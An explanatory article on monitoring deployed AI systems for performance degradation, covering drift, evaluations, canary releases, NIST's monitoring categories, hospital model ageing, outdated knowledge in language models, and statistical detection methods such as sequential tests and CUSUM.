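# Monitoring deployed AI systems for degradation, and what happens when monitors are disabled

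## What is monitored after an AI system is deployed?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people depend on it, mainly so that someone notices when it gets worse. It covers predictive models, which produce a score or a category (such as a patient's estimated risk of returning to hospital within 30 days), large language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a search engine or a payments system. Engineers have monitored ordinary software for crashes and slow responses for decades, but those checks are not enough for AI systems. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking and e-commerce, describes the typical failure as silent, meaning that the software keeps running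 but makes wrong decisions.

Suppose a retailer puts a support chatbot on its website in January. It rents a language model from a vendor, writes a prompt that contains its policies, and connects the model to its order database. Model, prompt, tools, filters and serving software together make up the deployed system, which is what customers actually meet. By June a good deal may have changed:

- The inputs. The retailer opens in Germany, and a fifth of the messages now arrive in German.
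- The correct answers. The returns window shrinks from 30 days to 14, so a reply that was right in January is wrong in June.
- The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The vendor swaps in a newer model.
- The prompt. Someone adds a line asking for shorter replies.
- The harness, which is the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. A new version drops old messages from long conversations sooner.
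- The serving hardware. The vendor moves traffic to different chips, whose arithmetic rounds differently.
- The users' behaviour. Customers learn that typing "complaint" gets them to a human faster.

The retailer makes some of these changes itself and may learn of the others late or not at all. Most do no harm, and the newer model may well be better. Degradation refers only to a lasting fall in the system's performance or safety, rather than a brief dip, measured against a stated baseline.

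### Terms

An evaluation is a fixed set of test tasks run on the system, on demand or on a schedule. For example, the retailer might keep 200 old customer questions with approved answers and ask the chatbot these questions every Monday. A monitor is a process that measures the system's live inputs, outputs or internal states and reports the results. It could be a script that draws 100 of yesterday's conversations, passes them to a reviewer and posts the score. The Monday questions are all in English, so the evaluation score will look fine in the week the German messages start. The monitor does cover German conversations, but a drop in its score may only mean that customers asked harder questions than last month.

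Either way, the reviewer scores outputs against ground truth, which is the correct answer or the real outcome. For the chatbot, this is the current returns policy; for the hospital's model, it is whether the patient came back. The operator then compares the result with a baseline, an earlier measurement such as 91% of sampled answers correct in the first month. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A chatbot that loses half a percentage point a week looks stable compared with the previous week, but after six months it is 13 points below its January score.

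Data drift is a change in the inputs to a system, such as the arrival of the German messages. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, such as when the returns window shrinks. A monitor that checks only inputs won't detect the new returns window, because customers ask about returns in the same words as before. The Monday evaluation won't detect it either if nobody updates the approved answers, because the outdated reply will still match them.

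A safeguard is a component that blocks or corrects an action. Suppose a retailer's filter stops any reply that contains another customer's address, and also logs each case and reports a weekly count, which makes it both a safeguard and a monitor. If an engineer turns off only the logging, the filter still protects customers, but the retailer can no longer tell whether leaks are becoming more frequent. If the engineer turns off only the blocking, the filter records the leaks without stopping them. An engineer who reports having "switched the filter off" could mean either. Losing the monitor can also leave customers less protected some months later, because the retailer will not fix a problem it does not know about.

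### What the usual measurements can show

Scored samples come closest to what an operator wants to know. A person, or a second language model acting as a judge, grades a selection of outputs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and found that every team using a model as a judge also kept people in the process. In the arrangement they describe, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the responses with low scores and a random portion of the rest. Sampling often misses rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

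For many systems the ground truth also comes late. The hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether its model was right, and Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose errors surface only as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Sometimes the outcome never arrives because the system's own action prevented it, a problem that participants raised in three of the sessions held by Leest and colleagues. If a risk score prompts early treatment and the patient stays well, the operator cannot easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

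Input statistics, such as the share of messages in each language, the average length and the number of blank fields, are much easier to collect because they need no ground truth. The same is true of output statistics, such as the share of patients that a model marks as high-risk. This probably explains what teams choose to record. In the focus groups, statistics on predictions came up in six of the seven sessions, statistics on inputs in five, and real outcomes in four. But a failed data job, a sales campaign or the season can all shift these statistics, and the size of the shift is a poor guide to whether anyone needs to act. Statistical tests can help to rule out chance, but they do not establish whether the change did harm.

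User feedback catches faults that nobody thought to measure, but it comes from an unrepresentative sample of users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a workshop participant who expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Users also cannot report errors they do not recognise. For example, a customer may well give a thumbs-up to a polite chatbot that gave them the wrong returns deadline.

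Refusal rates (the share of requests that the system declines) and flag rates (the share that a filter marks as suspect) are useful alarms because they often jump soon after a clumsy prompt edit. A drop in either rate is hard to interpret. If flags fall by half, fewer people may be sending abusive messages, or the filter may have become a stale monitor, which means it has lost accuracy because the system it monitors has changed.

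Latency, meaning the time to respond, and error rates show whether the service is up but almost nothing about whether its answers are good. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety declines. An agent may also reach a correct result through an unsafe action or a long loop of pointless tool calls, so the operator has to record the steps as well as the result.

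Incident reports are written accounts of harm or near-harm. They give details about consequences that rates leave out, but they don't show how common incidents are, because ten reports might come from a thousand conversations or ten million. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that incident collection depends heavily on news coverage, and the existing public databases each use their own criteria for what to include.

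### Canary releases and rollback

The retailer controls some of the changes on its list and can limit the damage from those in advance. In a canary release, the operator gives an update to a small share of traffic, say 2% of conversations, before everyone receives it. It compares the two groups for some hours or days, then widens the release or stops it. This is more reliable than comparing June with May because both groups cover the same period. If a shipping strike leads customers to send angry messages, both versions receive them. An A/B test splits traffic in a similar way, usually to find out which of two versions does better.

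The small share of traffic that makes a canary safe also limits what it can detect. If an update causes a serious error once in 10,000 conversations, a canary of 5,000 conversations will more likely than not contain no example of it. A canary can also miss faults that appear only under full load or after weeks of use. E-commerce practitioners told Leest and colleagues that small effects on business results are difficult to attribute to a model because everything else keeps changing too. Comparing the old version with the new one also doesn't reveal concept drift, because both can be wrong about the returns policy.

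Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, is a standard remedy for falling model performance. Practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) listed it alongside retraining. It works if the update caused the fall and the old version is still available. The retailer can restore its own prompt at any time, but it can return to last month's model only while the vendor still serves it. Pan and colleagues found teams running older models alongside newer ones because their prompts and workflows had come to depend on how one model behaved. An upgrade could break them even when the newer model was more capable.

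### NIST's six categories

The retailer's measurements cover a fairly narrow part of monitoring. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table illustrates with invented examples for the chatbot.

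| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that match current policy |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | Response times, failed order look-ups |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Whether customers can tell when the bot is guessing |
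| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other customers' addresses |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Whether chat logs disappear on the legal schedule |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Whether customers with weak English get fewer refunds |

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still "nascent". On functionality, the category nearest to degradation, workshop participants said that good ground truth, agreed baselines, thresholds for action and reliable ways to detect drift were missing. They also raised concerns about cost and about privacy, since checking a chatbot's answers usually means reading what customers wrote. Participants discussed human factors proportionally more than the papers did, and security proportionally less. Rao and colleagues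 suggest that research may be neglecting human factors.

NIST counts any measurement after an AI system's release as monitoring, including evaluations, so a company that reruns an old test set twice a year would qualify. Survey respondents asked whether they "monitor" could interpret the word just as broadly.

### How many operators monitor, and what they measure

Of the 91 practitioners in the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77% said they monitored their production systems: 47% with automated methods, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mix of these. They mostly tracked model performance, response time, use of computing resources and drift, and tracked fairness or privacy far less often. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, direct messages and a paid survey platform, and 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan, so the figures can't be generalized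 to the industry.

About three-quarters of the survey respondents who monitored had run into problems in live operation, compared with fewer than half of those who did not. Running into problems may have led people to monitor, but it could equally be that people who did not monitor missed problems they had. The survey results fit either explanation.

Other surveys suggest that monitoring is less common. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models had no monitoring at all. Leest and colleagues cite another in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves. Survey results differ partly because some count people and others count models. A person who monitors one model out of five counts as a "yes" in a survey of people, but their other four models each count as a "no" in a survey of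 models.

The best data on monitoring after deployment comes from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey with a 51% response rate. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% said they did not know, even though the questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

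For language models and agents, the samples are smaller and the methods rely on people. The survey by Pan and colleagues received answers about checking methods for 31 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied on human checking and 52% on a model as judge, with some using both. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set of curated tasks with expected answers, and worked from A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies from a single startup accelerator in the winter of 2025–26. Three had structured test sets with automated scoring, six fed A/B results back into development, and three depended entirely on user feedback after deployment. Seventeen of the 27 reported low confidence that a new model version or prompt was better than the last, and two reported none. These companies are few and young,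 but their answers fit the claim in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) that few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and latency. That paper offers no figures of its own for the claim.

It is hard to say whether the available monitoring tools would help. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 39 of which are the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests done offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live production.

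## Do AI systems get worse when nobody changes them?

Many do, but they decline at such different speeds that no general rate would be useful. A frozen model, meaning one whose weights nobody alters after release, computes the same function in its fifth year as on its first day. If its results get worse, then either its inputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers must have changed. (Updates can cause declines too, but those are a separate problem.)

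### How a risk score loses calibration

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate whether patients have a certain infection, based on a single pattern in their blood tests. Of the first 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection. The pattern appears in 90 of these 100 and in 90 of the 900 others, so half of the 180 patients with the pattern are infected. The model therefore gives a risk of 50% to patients with the pattern and 1.2% to everyone else (10 infections among 820 patients). These scores are well calibrated, meaning they match the actual infection rates.

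Then a vaccine halves the number of infections. The pattern still appears in 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, and the model still gives the same two scores.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before the vaccine | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 50 |
| With the pattern | 180 | 140 |
| Infected, among those with the pattern | 90 (50%) | 45 (32%) |
| Infected, among those without it | 10 (1.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
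| Infections that the model predicts | 100 | about 80 |

A doctor who treats every patient with a score of 50% used to be right half the time, but now that the infection is less common, the doctor is right about a third of the time. If the infection had become more common, the model would have underestimated the risk, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

The most common measure of a risk model, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), would not reveal any of this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here it is 0.90 both before and after the vaccine, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and that has not changed.

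In this simple case, the hospital can easily correct the scores by multiplying the odds behind each one by 9/19, because the odds of infection in the whole population fell from 1:9 to 1:19. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 9/19, or a risk of 32%, as in the table. This works only if the infection has become rarer but otherwise looks the same. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, calls this kind of change level drift. In structural drift, individual predictors gain or lose importance, and someone has to re-estimate the model. In the Silesian data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. A model from the earlier era still ranked later patients well and mainly got the overall level of risk wrong,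 apparently because the changes in its components partly cancelled out.

### Counting the models that decline

An early attempt to measure how often models age came from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard model types (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) to 32 datasets, which made 128 combinations. For each combination they simulated thousands of deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. Their measure was the relative error:

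relative error at age *d* = (mean squared error *d* days after training) / (mean squared error at training)

A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

The 91% is the share of combinations that declined, and it doesn't measure how far or how fast any of them did. The paper gives no cut-off for how much the error had to rise, or for how long, before a combination counted. The effect of a doubled error also depends on how accurate the model was at the start. The models initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in what they predicted. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error lowers the best of them from 90% to 80%, which many users could accept, and the weakest from 70% to 40%.

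The datasets were not a sample of deployed AI either. Fifteen recorded flight delays at American airports, eleven recorded share prices, and the other six covered hospital waiting times and the weather in Basel. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for pathology departments, cites the 91% figure with a warning that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from data drift, because some models got much worse on data that looked stable while others performed well despite obvious drift. Taken literally, this can't be quite right. The average error of a fixed function depends only on the inputs and outcomes in the data, so if the error rose, something in the data must have changed. A more defensible reading is that models differ in how sensitive they are to small changes, and that the harmful changes may not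 be the ones that stand out on a chart. This is still useful to operators, because it means that a drift alarm on the inputs is a poor substitute for measuring errors.

A more recent industrial study found less decline. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that the bank ING uses to forecast how much processor capacity and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. The study used 16 series of measurements, two from each of eight machines, covering about nine months of 2023. Without retraining, the model's error on most series either fluctuated a little around a steady level or jumped for a few weeks. The error rose steadily on five series, all of which measured memory.

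The two results don't really conflict, even though five out of 16 is far below 91%. Nine months is a short time for a slow decline to show, and Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues looked for a visible gradual trend, while Vela and colleagues also counted sudden failures. The ING data does show that not every frozen model declines steadily.

### Hospital models over several years

The longest records come from medicine, and one of them is fairly similar to the vaccine example. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations from 2013 at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the frozen models every quarter on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three models, and the readmission model changed most. The readmission rate fell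 from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, but patients' records listed more illness than before (renal failure, for example, rose from 11.5% of cases in 2013 to 14.6% over the following decade). The additional recorded illness probably pushed the model's risk estimates up while the real rate was going down.

Two Australian simulations tested models that predict, when a patient arrives at an emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. Hospitals can add up the predicted probabilities to forecast how many beds they need, so poor calibration makes the forecast less accurate. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used six years of data from a children's hospital in Perth, the first year for training and the other five for testing. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning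 hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model over six years at a general hospital in the same city. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to American health surveys up to 2024.

All of these studies replayed old data. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead tracked four systems for 18 to 24 months each while clinicians used them and nobody changed the models or their thresholds. It measured calibration by the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when high scores are too high and low scores too low.

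| Frozen model | Period compared | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, children's hospital | 2019 and 2024 | 0.852 → 0.799 | Daily error of 2.7 → 10.6 beds |
| Admission, general hospital | 2016–17 and average of 2018–23 | 0.860 → 0.875 | Daily error of 0.04 → 7.4 beds |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016 and 2024 | 0.864 → 0.850 | Actual cases per predicted case: 1.01 → 0.79 |
| Deterioration on wards | Before release and after month 6 | 0.82 → 0.78 | Slope 1.01 → 0.71 |
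| Sepsis | Same | 0.80 → 0.75 | Slope 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | Same | 0.84 → 0.82 | Slope 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | Same | 0.86 → 0.79 | Slope 1.03 → 0.89 |

The general hospital's starting bed error of 0.04 looks better than it should, because it comes from the data used to build the model. Even so, calibration got worse in every row of the table, while ranking held up well in several rows and improved slightly in one. If the general hospital had tracked only AUROC, it would have concluded that its model had improved, when the model was misjudging the need for beds by more than seven a day. The scan model is a partial exception, because its ranking had already slipped from 0.86 to 0.83 within six months.

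A model's scores can fall because the patients have become harder to predict, even if the model has not aged. The children's hospital study allows a check, because Williams and colleagues also ran a version that they retrained every week. Its AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.838 over the same years, so about a quarter of the frozen model's loss would have happened even with retraining. But the retrained model's bed error shrank from 2.5 to 1.8 beds, so the frozen model's much larger error does look like ageing.

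Kopanitsa's results need more caution. They come from one author and one healthcare organisation, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The systems were also in live use, so early treatment may have prevented some of the outcomes they predicted. The records would then show those predictions as false alarms, and enough false alarms will lower both the slope and the AUROC. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from successful treatment that the systems prompted, as Kopanitsa partly acknowledges. Probably his most useful finding is that missing inputs and late-arriving data tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. If that holds elsewhere, a slower laboratory or a new form could affect a frozen model more than a change in who comes to the hospital.

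Some models hold up well for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used data from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below both the 2017 model (0.878) and the best model, which came from 2013 (0.881). Given the other studies, though, a steady AUROC is weak evidence that the predicted risks were still accurate.

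### What ageing means for a language model

A language model with fixed weights encodes facts as they stood when its training data ended, known as its cutoff date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to count the facts that have since gone out of date. It uses facts that change from one holder to the next, such as who holds an office, and takes the full sequence of holders from Wikidata, a public database, as of 27 April 2026. A model can then name the current holder, a past holder, or nobody on the list. Naming a past holder is the typical error caused by outdated knowledge, and users may find it harder to spot than an invented name because the answer used to be true.

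*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models to pick the current medical recommendation from a list that also contained outdated ones. All of them did worse on newer guidelines, and average accuracy fell roughly linearly with the year of the guideline, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. The paper suggests that this is because older guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations and so appear more often in training text. If so, a model is already behind on recent medicine when it is released, even on guidelines published before its cutoff. The study did not test the same model in successive years, however, so it does not show how fast a deployed model declines. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which is mainly about legal questions, describes earlier work in which eight models did much worse on medical questions that required up-to-date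 verdicts and often gave the old answer.

Customers who rent a model may not know its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cutoff by testing the model on recent events, which also works when the vendor has declared no date.

Whether a test detects this kind of ageing can depend on how its questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on research papers spread over 26 months. Accuracy did not decline after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but it did when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. An operator who asks a language model to write a test of recent knowledge could therefore easily miss the decline.

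A system can also get worse when users bring new kinds of request, such as questions about a product that did not exist when the developers tested it, or when the tools and web pages it relies on change. A retailer's chatbot that looks up parcels on a courier's website may start giving wrong delivery dates after the courier redesigns the page, even though the retailer has changed nothing. A search tool helps with outdated facts, since the model can read this year's guideline, but it also makes the answers depend on pages that other people edit. There seem to be no published measurements of these effects comparable to those for outdated facts, perhaps because the effects depend so heavily on each company's tools and customers.

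### The shapes of decline

A gradual decline, like that of the five memory series at ING, shows up only over long periods and against a fixed baseline, such as the first months after release. For a risk model, the ratio of actual to predicted cases is worth plotting because it is easy to compute once outcomes arrive and would have exposed the vaccine problem. For a language model, the equivalent is a set of dated questions that someone keeps adding to, because a fixed set of old questions will never show that the model is missing new facts.

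Detecting sudden declines requires frequent checks on signals that don't depend on outcomes, such as the number of alerts or the share of blank fields. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, according to Davis and colleagues, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the hospital temporarily disabled it. A model with a good record can still fail suddenly. In one of Vela and colleagues' examples, a neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Sudden declines can also reverse. On one ING machine, the error in the processor forecasts rose steeply in the first weeks of testing and then fell back without any retraining, so a review at the end of the period would have found little wrong.

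Operators can misread seasonal declines. The pneumonia model in the veterans' study became more and less accurate over the course of each year, even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of models for flight delays and patient waiting times, although the data showed no obvious seasons. They also found that a neural network trained on three months of weather data had much stronger error cycles than one trained on a full year. An operator should compare this January with last January, which takes more than a year of records. Without those records, the team may mistake a winter dip for the start of a lasting decline, then credit the spring recovery to whatever it did in response.

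A decline can also affect only some users. Women made up 9% of the veterans' cases, so if accuracy fell by five points for women alone, the overall figure would drop by less than half a point. Operators can score each group separately, but small groups give noisy scores, and the result depends on the measure used. For the frozen pneumonia model, accuracy fell further for Black patients than for white patients, while the gap in calibration between them was mostly stable. Between men and women, the gap in accuracy widened over the decade, while the gap in calibration narrowed only because calibration got worse for men. Sometimes the affected cases don't belong to any group the operator has identified. Vela and colleagues found models whose typical error barely changed while the gap between their better and worse predictions grew, so it makes sense to track the worst quarter of errors alongside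 the average.

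## How can a real decline be told from noise?

Suppose reviewers mark 80% of the chatbot's sampled answers correct in May and 77% in June. It is hard to tell whether the drop is real or due to chance without knowing how many answers they scored.

### How many outputs to score

A measured accuracy varies from sample to sample even when the system stays the same. If an operator compares two versions with accuracies p₁ and p₂, and scores n outputs from each, the typical size of this variation in the difference (its standard error) is

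√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The operator also wants a good chance of catching a real fall, and the conventional target is 80% (the test's power). For that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

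n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 scored outputs per version (7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03²). A reviewer spending two minutes on each would need almost 100 hours per version.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small fall takes many scored outputs. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on 0.8% of traffic, about the share that a routing fault at Anthropic first affected in 2025. The affected users get twice as many wrong answers, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, to 79.84%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.161) / 0.0016², or about 980,000 scored outputs per version, which is too many to pay people to grade.

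Slicing the traffic makes this fault much easier to find. If the operator could score the affected requests separately, they would be comparing 80% accuracy with 60%, which takes only about 80 outputs per version. In practice, nobody knows in advance which slice to examine. Testing 50 slices (by server, language and so on) gives 50 chances of a false alarm, so the operator might test each at a stricter 0.1% significance level. That takes about 170 outputs per slice, or 8,500 in all, still less than 1% of 980,000. But one of the slices has to match the fault. If affected requests make up only half of a slice, accuracy there falls by 10 points instead of 20, and the required number of outputs nearly quadruples.

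The other way to greatly reduce the number of questions needed is to give both versions the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question, since a hard question then affects both versions alike. The reduction depends on how often the versions disagree. If only the old version is right on 6% of questions and only the new one on 3%, the fall is still 3 points, but about 780 questions are enough to detect it. If the versions disagreed on 34% of questions, as two unrelated systems with these accuracies would, pairing would not reduce the number needed. Pairing requires running both versions on the same inputs, so it suits evaluations and replayed traffic better than live monitoring.

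Language models add noise of their own because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller than one answer per question could.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. That would raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to between 24% and 43%. Counting ten rewordings of a question as ten independent questions can cause this error. Many comparisons have no error bars at all. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for statistical tests, re-analysed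 a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Looking every day

All of these numbers assume a single test, planned in advance, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy system has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests. Rerunning the test each day on all the data so far makes the tests overlap, which slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test will raise a false alarm if repeated for long enough. In the experiments in *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test of the kind the paper calls the industry default raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one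 dataset and 67% from another.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests (a Bonferroni correction). Running thirty tests at 0.17% each keeps the monthly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but each test needs about twice as many scored outputs to keep its power. The operator must also choose the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a monitor with no end date.

Sequential tests avoid this by staying valid at every look. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed one that works roughly as follows:

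1. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance, say 5 percentage points.
2. A baseline sample gives an upper confidence limit on the normal error rate. If the measured rate is 20% and the margin is 2.5 points, the limit is 22.5%.
3. After each newly scored output, the operator computes a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since monitoring began. The method makes the whole sequence of limits correct at once with high probability, instead of each limit separately.
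4. The alarm goes off if the lower limit ever exceeds 27.5%, the baseline's upper limit plus the tolerance.

If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance that this test *ever* raises an alarm is at most the level the operator chose, such as 5%.

Some tests can be checked any number of times without raising the risk of a false alarm above a set limit. For example, a gambler could start with $1 and bet on each output that the true error rate is above 20%. If the rate is 20% or lower, the odds never favor the gambler, who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the rate is above 20%. Statisticians call this kind of running evidence an e-process.

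Because the test tracks errors, it can ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, using distorted images and a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, though a human reader would arguably find that change the mildest.

This protection makes the test slower and less sensitive. If the test has a 5-point tolerance, a 3-point fall can set it off only as a false alarm. The average since monitoring began also changes slowly. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers with a 20% error rate, and then the rate jumps to 40%. Even ignoring statistical margins, it takes another 6,000 answers to bring the overall average up to 27.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution, which is to start a fresh test at every time point and raise the alarm as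 soon as any of them does. This changes the guarantee, because the procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average only after at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the false-alarm level of each test.

Later work has adapted sequential tests to particular problems. Farran's monitor, for example, tracks a model's calibration. On a standard benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer to detect them when they affected only part of the input range.

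### CUSUM step by step

If an operator expects that a sudden change will come sooner or later, the classic tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps one running total. Suppose the chatbot normally fails on 20% of scored outputs, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 23%. Each output adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that result is at 23% than at 20%:

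- a failure adds ln(0.23/0.20) = +0.140
- a success adds ln(0.77/0.80) = −0.038

If the total would go below zero, it resets to zero. The total is therefore Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), where ℓₜ is the latest log-likelihood ratio, and the alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Starting from zero, the sequence success, failure, failure, success gives totals of 0, 0.140, 0.280 and 0.241. The reset prevents months of good results from delaying a later alarm, as they would with a long-run average.

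While the system is healthy, the total drifts down by about 0.0026 per output and stays near zero. After the failure rate rises to 23%, it drifts up by

0.23 × 0.1398 − 0.77 × 0.0382 = 0.0027

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two failure rates, and it measures how much evidence of the change each output provides on average. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the resulting speed limit in these terms. To achieve an average run length of γ observations between false alarms, a detector has to accumulate about ln γ of evidence before it stops. Dividing this by the evidence per observation gives the detection delay:

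delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL divergence

For a run length of one million scored outputs between false alarms, the detection delay is 13.8 / 0.0027, or about 5,100 scored outputs. An operator who scores 1,000 outputs a day would detect a real decline about five days after it began and get a false alarm about every three years.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that no method can beat this rate as the run length grows towards infinity, and that CUSUM reaches it. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's worst-case measure of delay if the threshold precisely meets the false-alarm limit, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024). But the approximation is quite pessimistic for a change this small. With a threshold of 13.8, false alarms would be several hundred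 million outputs apart on average. A standard refinement, which treats the total as a continuous random walk, gives a threshold of about 8 and a delay of about 2,500 for a run length of one million. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold by simulation.

The amount of evidence in each observation usually affects detection speed far more than the threshold does. The hallucination detector in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses signals with an estimated divergence of 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word), over a thousand times what a scored answer provides in the chatbot example. With signals that strong, a detector can respond within a few tokens.

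CUSUM depends on assumptions about both the baseline failure rate and the degraded rate it is meant to detect. The chart above climbs whenever the failure rate exceeds about 21.5%, so it would miss a permanent rise to 21%. If the true baseline were 22% instead of 20%, the chart would climb even though nothing had changed. This mistake is quite possible, because a baseline measured on 1,000 outputs has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The operator should probably put more effort into measuring the baseline than into fine-tuning the threshold.

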